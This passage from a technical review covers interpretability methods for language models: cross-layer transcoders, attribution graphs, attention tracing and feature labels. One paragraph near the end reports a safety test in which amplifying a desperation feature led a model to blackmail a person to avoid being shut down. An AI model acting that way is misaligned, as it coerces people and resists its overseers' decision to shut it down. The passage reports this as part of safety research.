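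Suppose a model computes a feature once, and the feature stays in all eight layers with a strength of 1. A dictionary could read it from only one layer, which would give a functional coherence of 1. Another dictionary could average all eight copies. Removing any one copy would then reduce the result by an eighth, so the functional coherence would be 8. These scores are as far apart as possible, even though the model's computation is the same in both cases.

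Coherence can therefore be low even when several layers compute a feature together. If layers 3, 4 and 5 each compute part of a feature, the finished feature is in the stream after layer 5, and a dictionary can read it there without using activations from the earlier layers. The finding that standard crosscoder features depend on about two layers doesn't show that the model computes them in two layers.

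A feature that is computed once and carried forward can also have high coherence, especially if the dictionary was trained with masking. Masking can remove any layer's activation, so the dictionary does better if it can find the same information in another layer. Training with masking therefore favors features with copies in several layers, and carrying a feature forward produces such copies. In the scattered AND network, by contrast, each layer contributes a different part of the answer. Masking may help researchers find features that remain available over many layers, but the resulting spread is partly a product of the training method.

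### Testing the model's own layers

Interventions on the model give better evidence. Csordás and colleagues mostly studied Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, on 10 examples from a set of school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often had a large effect on what later layers computed. Skipping a layer in the second half affected later layers much less, although the second-half layers were about as important for the model's predictions. Most layers in the second half therefore seem to contribute to the predictions without relying much on one another's outputs.

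*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences, where skipping later layers usually had little effect on the remaining computation. Several of these models also had a group of early layers with little influence on later ones.

Cross-layer superposition would require independent layers, but independent layers could also be computing different features. Csordás and colleagues tested whether layers add to what is already in the residual stream by comparing the direction of each layer's output with the direction of the stream it received. If features are orthogonal, a positive similarity means the layer strengthens existing features, a negative one means it erases them, and one near zero means it writes new ones. After the earliest layers, much of the first half of the model tended to erase features. The similarity turned positive around the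 middle.

This means that layers in the second half tend to strengthen features already in the stream without depending much on one another. That pattern fits both cross-layer superposition and a form of amplification in which the first half computes a feature and many later layers read and strengthen it in parallel. Csordás and colleagues warn that superposition makes the similarities harder to interpret, and that a layer that writes new features while strengthening old ones would appear only to strengthen old ones.

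Their comparison of shallow and deep Qwen models gives some indirect support for joint computation. They trained linear maps to predict a deeper model's activations from a shallower one's, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seemed to spread similar computations over more layers instead of adding new kinds of computation at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expect cross-layer superposition when a model has more layers than a computation has steps, and this result suggests that deep models often have these extra layers. But the match would be much the same if the extra layers were making small amplifications.

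Persistence and multi-step circuits therefore have clearer support in trained language models than cross-layer superposition does. To test for cross-layer superposition, researchers could choose a feature, measure how much each layer contributes to it, and hide each contributing layer's output from the others. They would also need to remove the feature to check that the model uses it. In the layer-by-layer tests by Csordás and colleagues, a few pairs of layers, not always close together, had strong direct effects on each other. This suggests that one layer was building on the other's result, as in a multi-step circuit.

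## Do cross-layer transcoders show the model's own steps?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can merge a chain of seven Copenhagen features because a feature that reads one layer may write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that this also lets a CLT leave out steps the model takes. Suppose features A produce features B in one layer, and B produce features C in the next. A CLT can learn features that read A and write both B and C directly. It would reconstruct the model's activity correctly, but its graph would show no path from B to C. An analyst using the graph to tell whether the model worked out an answer or recalled it could draw the wrong conclusion.

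### A two-step network with known weights

Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew exactly which steps it takes. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has a residual stream and two MLPs but no attention. The first MLP has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
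- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Neuron e outputs 1 when a is true and b is false, and f outputs 1 in the opposite case. Their sum is therefore 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second MLP has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, the first MLP gives e = 1, f = 0, g = 0 and h = 1, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, which means true. If we change d to −1, h drops to 0 and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. If we remove the first MLP's output from the second's input, i is 0 for every input, so the second step depends on the first. The two layers therefore form a multi-step circuit rather than sharing the computation of a single feature.

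Lange and colleagues then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both MLPs perfectly without using any second-layer features. In the run they examined most closely, eight first-layer features produced the whole reconstruction. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the correct values for both MLPs. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

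A simplified version shows how one layer can be enough. Consider the feature

F = ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

For the input above, F = ReLU(4 − 3) = 1. Flipping any of the four inputs lowers the sum by 2, so F is 0 for the other 15 combinations. When F is active, it can write e = 1 and h = 1 to the first MLP's output and i = 1 to the second's. Four such features, one for each true case, always give the correct value of i. They form a lookup table that replaces the two-step calculation.

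A per-layer transcoder has to use a second-layer feature to rebuild the second MLP's output. The one that Lange and colleagues trained recovered the network's real second step. Its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and were active only when the answer was true.

### Why skipping a step is cheap

Lange and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty. Some first-layer features must be active for the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to reconstruct the first MLP's output. If those features also write to the second MLP's output, they add an output vector without adding an active feature. Some CLTs have no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features, but the extra vector doesn't count toward that number either.

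Anthropic's penalty for a feature of strength z is tanh(c‖D‖z), where D is its output vectors joined end to end. Suppose that cz = 2 and that each output vector has length 1:

- one feature writing to one layer costs tanh(2) ≈ 0.96
- one feature writing to two layers costs tanh(2√2) ≈ 0.99
- two features writing to one layer each cost 2 × tanh(2) ≈ 1.93

The second output vector adds about 0.03 to the penalty, whereas a second feature adds 0.96.

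However, a lookup table can require many dictionary entries. A network that combined ten XORs in the same two-step way would need 21 neurons, but a table of its true cases would need 1,024 features. Only one of these would be active at a time, so the penalty would not discourage the table, but it might not fit in a dictionary of limited size. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible on larger problems, which would make a CLT more likely to learn the model's real intermediate steps.

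### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If CLTs skip steps in language models, their early layers should have a disproportionate share of the active features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number was similar across layers, even though they were also trained jointly.

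They also compared two sets of attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, one made with the CLT that Hanna and colleagues released and the other with Google's per-layer transcoders. They give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another. In the CLT graphs, features in the first two layers made nearly all the contribution to the model's top answer, while in the per-layer graphs, features at all depths contributed fairly evenly.

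Both results fit the theory, but a faithful CLT would also shift activity towards early layers. If a model computes a Copenhagen feature in layer 1 and only repeats it in later layers, the CLT should record it once, in layer 1. We can't tell from the number of features in each layer whether the CLT has removed a copy or a step of the computation. The two dictionaries in the Gemma comparison also came from different groups and were trained differently.

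A more specific disagreement involved the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, this prediction came from two groups of late features. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model combines general knowledge of grammar with a few licence-specific connections that supply the memorised word.

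The CLT graph also contained features that promote "sell", but their input came mainly from features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active on almost everything. This looks like pure memorisation. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the CLT to the verb-list features.

The verb-list features seem to be general. They were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering the model against them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. But these results don't prove that the model uses the features as a step. Steering along a late feature that writes towards present-tense verbs will affect the tense of the output whether or not the model normally computes that feature. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT may be accurate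 in this case and that the extra structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

### Whether matching the model's answers is enough

In an online discussion of the work, one reader suggested that the licence example showed only that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss features in middle layers, and that they were working on more cases. The reader also asked whether the skipped step in the toy network matters, since a single layer can solve the task. The researchers answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and the original used two steps.

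Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and proposed testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. The simplified lookup table fails this test. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the original network gives e = 2 and i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, but all four lookup features are 0, so the table predicts i = 0.

Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but argued that this is not enough. One model could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and they would give the same answer to every problem while taking different steps.

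Two mechanisms that behave the same on ordinary inputs can respond differently to an intervention. For the input we worked through, setting e to 0 in the XOR network changes i from 1 to 0. Doing the same in the lookup table leaves i at 1, because F writes to i directly. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to monitor or edit the intermediate step, even if the model received only ordinary inputs.

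In a related objection, Šekrst and Geld argue that judging CLTs by their outputs counts two mechanisms as equally faithful if they always produce the same outputs in tests. They give more weight to experiments such as swapping Texas features for California ones, which makes the model answer "Sacramento". The original model produces that answer, so if a CLT misrepresented the computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear.

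### Anthropic's perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues discussed the same risk when they introduced attribution graphs based on CLTs. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how much a replacement model uses the original's mechanisms, beyond matching its outputs. In the per-layer graph of their Copenhagen example, some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, starting a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT's graph merges the Copenhagen features, so the loop disappears. If the original model contains this loop, the CLT is unfaithful. But the per-layer graph can't establish that the loop exists there, because that graph also describes a replacement model.

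To test the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much downstream features changed. The influence shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which effects would be large.

Part of this agreement is almost guaranteed. The researchers ablate a feature by removing its contribution to the original model's MLP outputs over a few layers. With attention patterns frozen, the direct effect on a later feature follows from the same weights that define the edge between the two features. If a graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, ablating A will weaken B almost automatically, so the informative test is whether C weakens too.

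A graph that skips a step can also pass this test. Suppose we ablate the lookup feature F in the XOR network by removing the values of e and h that it writes. The original second MLP then receives nothing from the first, so i drops to 0. This confirms the prediction that F influences i, but doesn't show that the influence passes through e and h. To find the missing step, we would have to intervene on the link between the two MLPs.

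In a more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to the original model and to the local replacement model, which includes the CLT's errors for the prompt, and compared how the changes spread. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A similarity of 1 would mean that the effects pointed in the same direction, so 0.8 means they were about 37 degrees apart.

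Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers away, but much less well many layers away. Over more layers, the direction of the effects drifted gradually, but their size could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that this happens partly because the local model doesn't recalculate the normalisation of the residual stream.

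The successful interventions in the researchers' case studies are consistent with this because they were a less demanding test. The researchers usually changed whole supernodes, checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, and chose the layer at which the intervention worked best. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original strength, rather than to zero, for inhibition to change the output.

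CLT graphs have passed another causal test. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built two graphs for each prompt, one explaining the model's next token and one explaining the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating features found only in the toxicity graph reduced the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Ablating features found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but lowered the toxicity score by only 0.7.

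The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Ablating the probe's own features changed the next token on 25% of prompts in Gemma and had almost no effect on the truthfulness score in Llama 3.2 1B. The toxicity result shows a CLT graph can identify features with the predicted effects. It doesn't test whether the graph shows the steps between them, because a lookup feature would also change the output when ablated.

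### Whether per-layer transcoders are more faithful

Per-layer transcoders recovered the XOR network's steps, but Ameisen and colleagues did not find them generally more faithful than CLTs. In the perturbation tests, the two had broadly similar cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest ones, errors then accumulated slightly faster.

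Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a single-layer transcoder can also learn the wrong mechanism. The original network outputs the absolute value of each input, using

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder normally learns these two features for each input. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, with a value of 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the rest. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this point and produced the whole output. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, so it favoured memorising the point, which the original network did not do.

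Olah notes that replacing a model one layer at a time limits how far the transcoders' mechanisms can diverge from the model's, because each transcoder has to match the model's real state after a single nonlinear step. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained, because it can predict a later layer's output without reading that layer's input.

Research on image models suggests that CLTs don't always shift computation to early layers. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text. Both versions divide an image into patches and use one token for each patch, plus a token that summarises the whole image. The models largely kept their accuracy at classifying images when CLTs replaced the MLPs in later layers, or when they replaced the MLPs in every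 layer for the summary token only.

For the patch tokens, features from a given layer accounted for most of that layer's own MLP output, while contributions for the summary token came from many earlier layers. All the CLTs in the study used training methods that put little or no penalty on extra output vectors, which favored skipping steps. The patch computations still did not move into the first layers, which suggests that the size of the problem depends on the model and the type of token. But the study had no independent record of the models' real steps, so it could not show whether the contributions to the summary token were faithful.

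### Newer tests and training methods

In a September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no standalone audit of the faithfulness of CLTs or attribution graphs comparable to those for SAEs. Some newer work compares the parts of a transcoder directly with the network it replaces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Two functions can give the same output for an input but have different Jacobians, because they may respond differently to small changes in that input.

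In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the original MLP had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means a perfect match in direction. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely matched single MLP neurons. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared weights instead of Jacobians in cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer it read from, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They tentatively take this to mean that the connections across layers are unfaithful. But a feature that several layers really computed together would also need to write to several layers and might not resemble any single neuron. The correlation could therefore come from skipped steps or from the joint computation that CLTs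 are meant to capture.

Training a replacement to match the model's final output does not solve the problem. The cross-layer transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained this way were as brittle as their per-layer transcoders, because both had learned to compensate for errors elsewhere in the replacement.

Mixing original and replaced layers can expose this kind of compensation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tests sparse adapters by substituting them for only some of a model's layers. When the training loss included a "bridging" term, the mixed models stayed close to the original. Without that term, the error in the adapters' internal activations remained low, but the mixed models' predictions diverged substantially more. Low reconstruction error therefore did not guarantee that the individual layers were interchangeable with the original ones.

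The most direct remedy Lange and colleagues propose is to penalise the length of a feature's output vector at each layer separately, so that writing to two layers incurs about the same penalty as using two features. They had not tested it, but another researcher who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. They also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. This would rule out long shortcuts and reduce the computation needed for training, but a CLT could still skip steps within that range.

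Olah proposes penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

In the absolute-value network, a small change to the first input should affect only the first output. The memorised feature makes that change affect the first three outputs, so the penalty discourages the feature. Adding the penalty removed the feature, although some others remained slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder could learn to manipulate its Jacobian, and that matching the original network's Jacobian exactly may be undesirable because superposition adds irrelevant effects to it.

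This penalty would be harder to apply to a CLT. In the XOR network, a layer-by-layer version would detect the skipped step, because changing e affects the original second MLP but not a CLT with no active second-layer features. However, it would also penalise a CLT for correctly merging a feature that two layers compute together. A merged feature that reads only the earlier layer doesn't respond to changes in the later layer's input, though the original MLP there does. A training method for CLTs would need to distinguish these cases by testing whether the later layer depends on what the earlier one wrote.

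## Can a node or edge in an attribution graph be read on its own?

Even if a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced every step of the original model, an analyst might not be able to interpret one node or edge of its graph in isolation. An edge's meaning can depend on why an attention head moved information between two tokens. A node's meaning can depend on which features were inactive, which other features play the same role on the prompt, and which later features it connects to. Better tools would reduce these dependences, but part of each would remain even with a feature dictionary that made no errors and contained exactly the features the model uses.

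### Why the model attends where it does

Because Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, their graphs do not explain why the model attended to "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt or to option B in the multiple-choice question.

Because an attribution graph holds attention fixed, it can also make a token look unimportant. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG", and the graph gives the word "National" very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly affects attention. Their perturbation tests also held attention fixed, so the tests could not check this.

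Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap by tracing attention to pairs of features. An attention head scores each token it could attend to by comparing that token's vector, k, with the current token's vector, q:

score = qᵀWk

Here W is a matrix that comes from the head's weights. Suppose q is a sum of features with strengths aᵢ and directions vᵢ, and k is a sum of features with strengths bⱼ and directions uⱼ. Then

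score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(vᵢᵀWuⱼ)

plus some terms for constants and reconstruction errors. Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one on each token.

One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". Two kinds of pair helped direct attention to "Sue", while the cross pairs contributed little. The table shows this pattern with invented numbers.

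| Feature on the current token | "Token after 'Mary'" feature on "Sue" | "Name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 |

The attention score is 5, and the "token after 'Mary'" feature on "Sue" contributes 3 of it. That feature would contribute nothing if the current token lacked the "Mary" feature. A perfect dictionary would not remove this dependence, because it comes from the way attention multiplies two vectors.

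For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues found that some heads matched first-name features on "Sally" with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr", and copied the "Aunt" information onto "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads then attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles specifically. To test this, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what a selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads read at "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

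On the multiple-choice question, the attention heads that carried the answer attended to "correct answer" features. Moving those features from option B to another option changed the model's answer, as this account predicts. But error nodes hid some of the inputs to the "correct answer" features, so it is unclear how the model matched 1945 to the question.

Knowing which features an edge connects may not be enough to explain the model's answer. Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and asked whether it is red, it answers "No". In the first graph, features on "banana" activate a feature for plausible properties. In the second, a broadly similar set activates a feature for discordant statements. The difference comes from the attention heads between these features. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does so when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues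 weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

### What it costs to explain attention

Pairing features creates many terms. If 100 features are active on each of two tokens, the score has 10,000 feature pairs, and every head has its own score for every pair of tokens. Researchers can sort the terms by size, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that looking at a single head may still be misleading if several heads share one behaviour.

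Linking the pairs to an edge is also difficult because the analyst must know which heads carried it. If an edge spans five layers in a model with 12 heads per layer, the signal can pass through one head or bypass them all at each layer, which gives 13⁵ (about 370,000) routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Their graphs therefore lack the short paths of a CLT graph. Effects that pass through MLPs are also no longer linear, so an edge may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt under study.

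The attention a token receives depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. The softmax function turns scores into attention weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If "Sue" scores 5 and the only other token scores 3, "Sue" receives 88% of the attention. If the other token's score rises to 5, "Sue" receives 50%, even though none of its own feature pairs have changed. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of all the competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to find the important negative contributions.

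*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) takes this competition into account. For a given head and pair of tokens, its method, ACC++, splits what earlier components wrote into "signals". Each signal is one component's output along one direction that the head reads. ACC++ removes the most influential signals until the attention weight falls below a threshold. On the Mary-and-John task in Gemma 2 2B, its graphs averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges. An earlier version, which approximated attention with a linear function and chose signals less precisely, averaged 688 nodes and 7,086 edges.

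ACC++ needs no replacement model, but its signals are often hard to describe. In an automated test, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B had a description that reliably distinguished their strongest examples from random text. Signals also changed with the wording of the task. In GPT-2, heads received different signals depending on the order of the names, so a description of an edge that fits one prompt may not fit another.

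The number of important terms may be manageable. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examined heads from the Mary-and-John circuit in Pythia and reports that their scores generally came to depend on fewer directions during training. A more drastic remedy is to change the model. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters to use only about 0.4% of their attention connections without increasing their prediction loss. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges, but they explain the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

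Open tools are beginning to include explanations of attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs on Neuronpedia that list the feature pairs driving each attention unit. Other recent graphs still omit these explanations. Palit and colleagues, for example, treat attention as constant when they trace the inputs to a linear probe.

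### Features that stay silent

An attribution graph contains only active features, so it leaves out any feature that others have suppressed, even if the model gave its answer because that feature was inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 0, a "known person" feature contributes −1.5 to it, and its other inputs add up to 1.0. The total is −0.5, so the "can't answer" feature stays inactive and the model attempts an answer. If the "known person" feature is active by mistake, the model may invent an answer. The graph will show the path to the invented answer but omit the suppressed feature that could have prevented it.

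An analyst who already suspects a particular feature can add it to the graph and trace what suppressed it, but finding that feature among tens of millions of inactive ones is hard. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". They kept every feature that was active on at least one prompt in a pair, so the "can't answer" features were included even though they were inactive for Jordan.

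Comparing prompts narrows the search, but often not by enough. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs with a total of 425,984 features across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. About 10,700 to 31,100 of these features (2.5% to 7.3%) changed activation between the original and altered versions of a prompt. The analyst also has to choose the right contrast. Comparing Jordan with a famous footballer would probably reveal features for different sports but not the "can't answer" features, which would likely be inactive on both prompts.

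Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation could activate, which wouldn't need a second prompt. This search could miss features with more than one suppressor. If a "known person" feature and a "known answer" feature each contributed −1.5 in the example above, removing either would leave a total of −0.5, so the "can't answer" feature would become active only if the analyst removed both.

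A perfect dictionary would make the suppressed features easier to recognise, but nearly all its features would still be inactive on any given prompt. Which inactive features matter depends on what the analyst wants to compare the prompt with. For example, explaining why the model didn't refuse requires a different comparison from explaining why it didn't name another sport.

### Features at the wrong level of detail

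A single feature is often narrower than the description an analyst wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only features that promoted the word on some. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. A node labelled "say 'during'" would therefore mean something like "say 'during' in this kind of sentence", and an analyst could not assume that it would appear the next time the model used the word.

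Splitting can also leave gaps in general features. For example, a dictionary may have a feature for US cities that does not activate on New York or Los Angeles because more specific features cover them. An analyst who looked only at the general feature could wrongly conclude that the model had failed to recognise New York as a US city.

The usual remedy is to group related features into a supernode. On the acronym prompt, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, and all three promote the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues group them. They also include features with several meanings if one of those meanings is relevant. The Michael Jordan supernode, for example, contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Supernodes make a graph much easier to read, but they are specific to the prompt. If a question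 were about digital cameras, the initial D would be irrelevant and the features might belong in different groups.

Grouping the features in an attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups, which cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one. For 97 of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the groups included one for the intermediate step, in this case Texas. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

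Patel and colleagues also compared their groups of features with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature among ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 81% of the time for automated groups made from the top 50 features, and 67% of the time for the human groups. This test favours the automated method, which forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions. When the model had to recognise text that activated a group's features, the two kinds of group scored about the same, at 82%. On arithmetic, the automated labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism. The method doesn't use information about where features are or how they contribute to one another, which matters in a circuit that combines several partial results.

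In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group neurons by what they do in the circuit. For each neuron, they measure how much every token in the prompt contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. They then calculate how similar two neurons are on each measure and take the harmonic mean. Similarities of 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for outputs give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to similar text but have different effects. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 14% to 20% for standard clustering methods. The researchers still have to choose the number of groups.

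Some excess detail comes from current dictionaries, and researchers have proposed reducing it with "Matryoshka" SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together. For now, it can be hard to tell whether a combination of narrow features reflects the model or the dictionary. For example, Lindsey and colleagues report that models seem to find rhymes for "bent" using features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with dedicated rhyme features. The model may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one rhyme feature into pieces.

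Lindsey and colleagues note that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because their training preserves information but not the arrangement of representations. For example, a model may represent numbers along a smooth curve, while the transcoder represents them with many separate lookup features. The graph then traces one calculation, such as 57 + 39, without showing the general rule for adding two numbers.

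A perfect dictionary with several levels would fix the features that are too narrow or have gaps, but the analyst would still have to choose which level to use. "Digital" can matter as a word, a topic or an initial letter, and the analyst can tell which only by looking at what the rest of the circuit does with it.

### What a feature's label leaves out

Analysts usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly and the output tokens it directly promotes, but both can mislead. One of the addition features that Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled responds to the digit pair 6 and 9. They first thought it detected sums ending in 5, because the examples often contained such a sum.

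Arora and colleagues argue that these labels rely too heavily on what happens at a single token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. They also scored human labels for groups of neurons on a set of questions about capitals. The labels were better at predicting which tokens activated a group (average correlation 0.78) than at predicting the group's effect on the output (0.65).

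In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two CLT features in similar middle layers that both seemed to represent green. They were active on the same token, had similar top examples and promoted words related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

The features' downstream connections explained the difference. The feature that affected the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other was connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. Goel and colleagues therefore asked the model for the hex value of green, and this time inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

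To find connections that matter in practice, they used target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), a measure that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced. For a source feature i and a later feature j, it is

TWERA = V × E[zᵢzⱼ] / E[zⱼ]

where V is the virtual weight, zᵢ and zⱼ are the features' activations, and E is the average over a large amount of text. Suppose a source has a virtual weight of 0.5 to each of two later features. If its average activation is 2 when the first is active and 0.1 when the second is, weighting by the later feature's strength, the TWERA values are 1.0 and 0.05. The measure discounts connections between features that rarely occur together.

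Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five features with similar labels. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to have this effect. The score is the correct feature's rank minus one, divided by the number of features in the group minus one, so ranking the correct feature first scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

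| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and directly promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions from top examples alone were little better than chance, although the researchers had deliberately chosen features that were hard to tell apart. Downstream connections helped more than promoted tokens, but even with all the information, the predictions were far from reliable. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

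The method was useful in a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Goel and colleagues examined several features related to desperation, most of which connected to features about discussing it. Only one of these had connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, and it was the only one that led the model to blackmail when amplified.

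Work on SAEs has found a similar gap between what activates a feature and what the feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that is active on the word "primary" and, judging by its output direction, promotes related words. Amplifying it did not steer the text usefully, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". Features were better for steering when amplifying them made their associated words more likely in the final output.

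This gap is largely in how analysts use current dictionaries, because the connections are already available to examine. *Circuit Insights* (2025), for example, uses transcoder weights and attributions to help label features automatically. But TWERA misses suppression when one feature always turns another off. The two are never active together, so their TWERA is zero however strong the connection is.

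Even if we knew all of a feature's connections, its effect would still depend on the input. The hex-code feature determined the answer to a question about hex codes but made no difference to one about grass. Steering a feature can also affect its neighbours. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that steering a feature whose direction is close to many others can change whether a model refuses a request at a much lower strength than steering an isolated feature. A perfect dictionary would still contain such neighbours if the model stores features in superposition.

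## How much behaviour rests on many weak contributions?

An analyst who interprets each unit together with its neighbours still has to decide how many units to include. If a few strong units produce most of a behaviour, explaining those may be enough. But a behaviour may also need thousands of contributions, each too small to notice alone. The evidence so far points to a mixture, in which a few units account for much of what researchers measure and a very large number account for the rest.

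### What pruned graphs leave out

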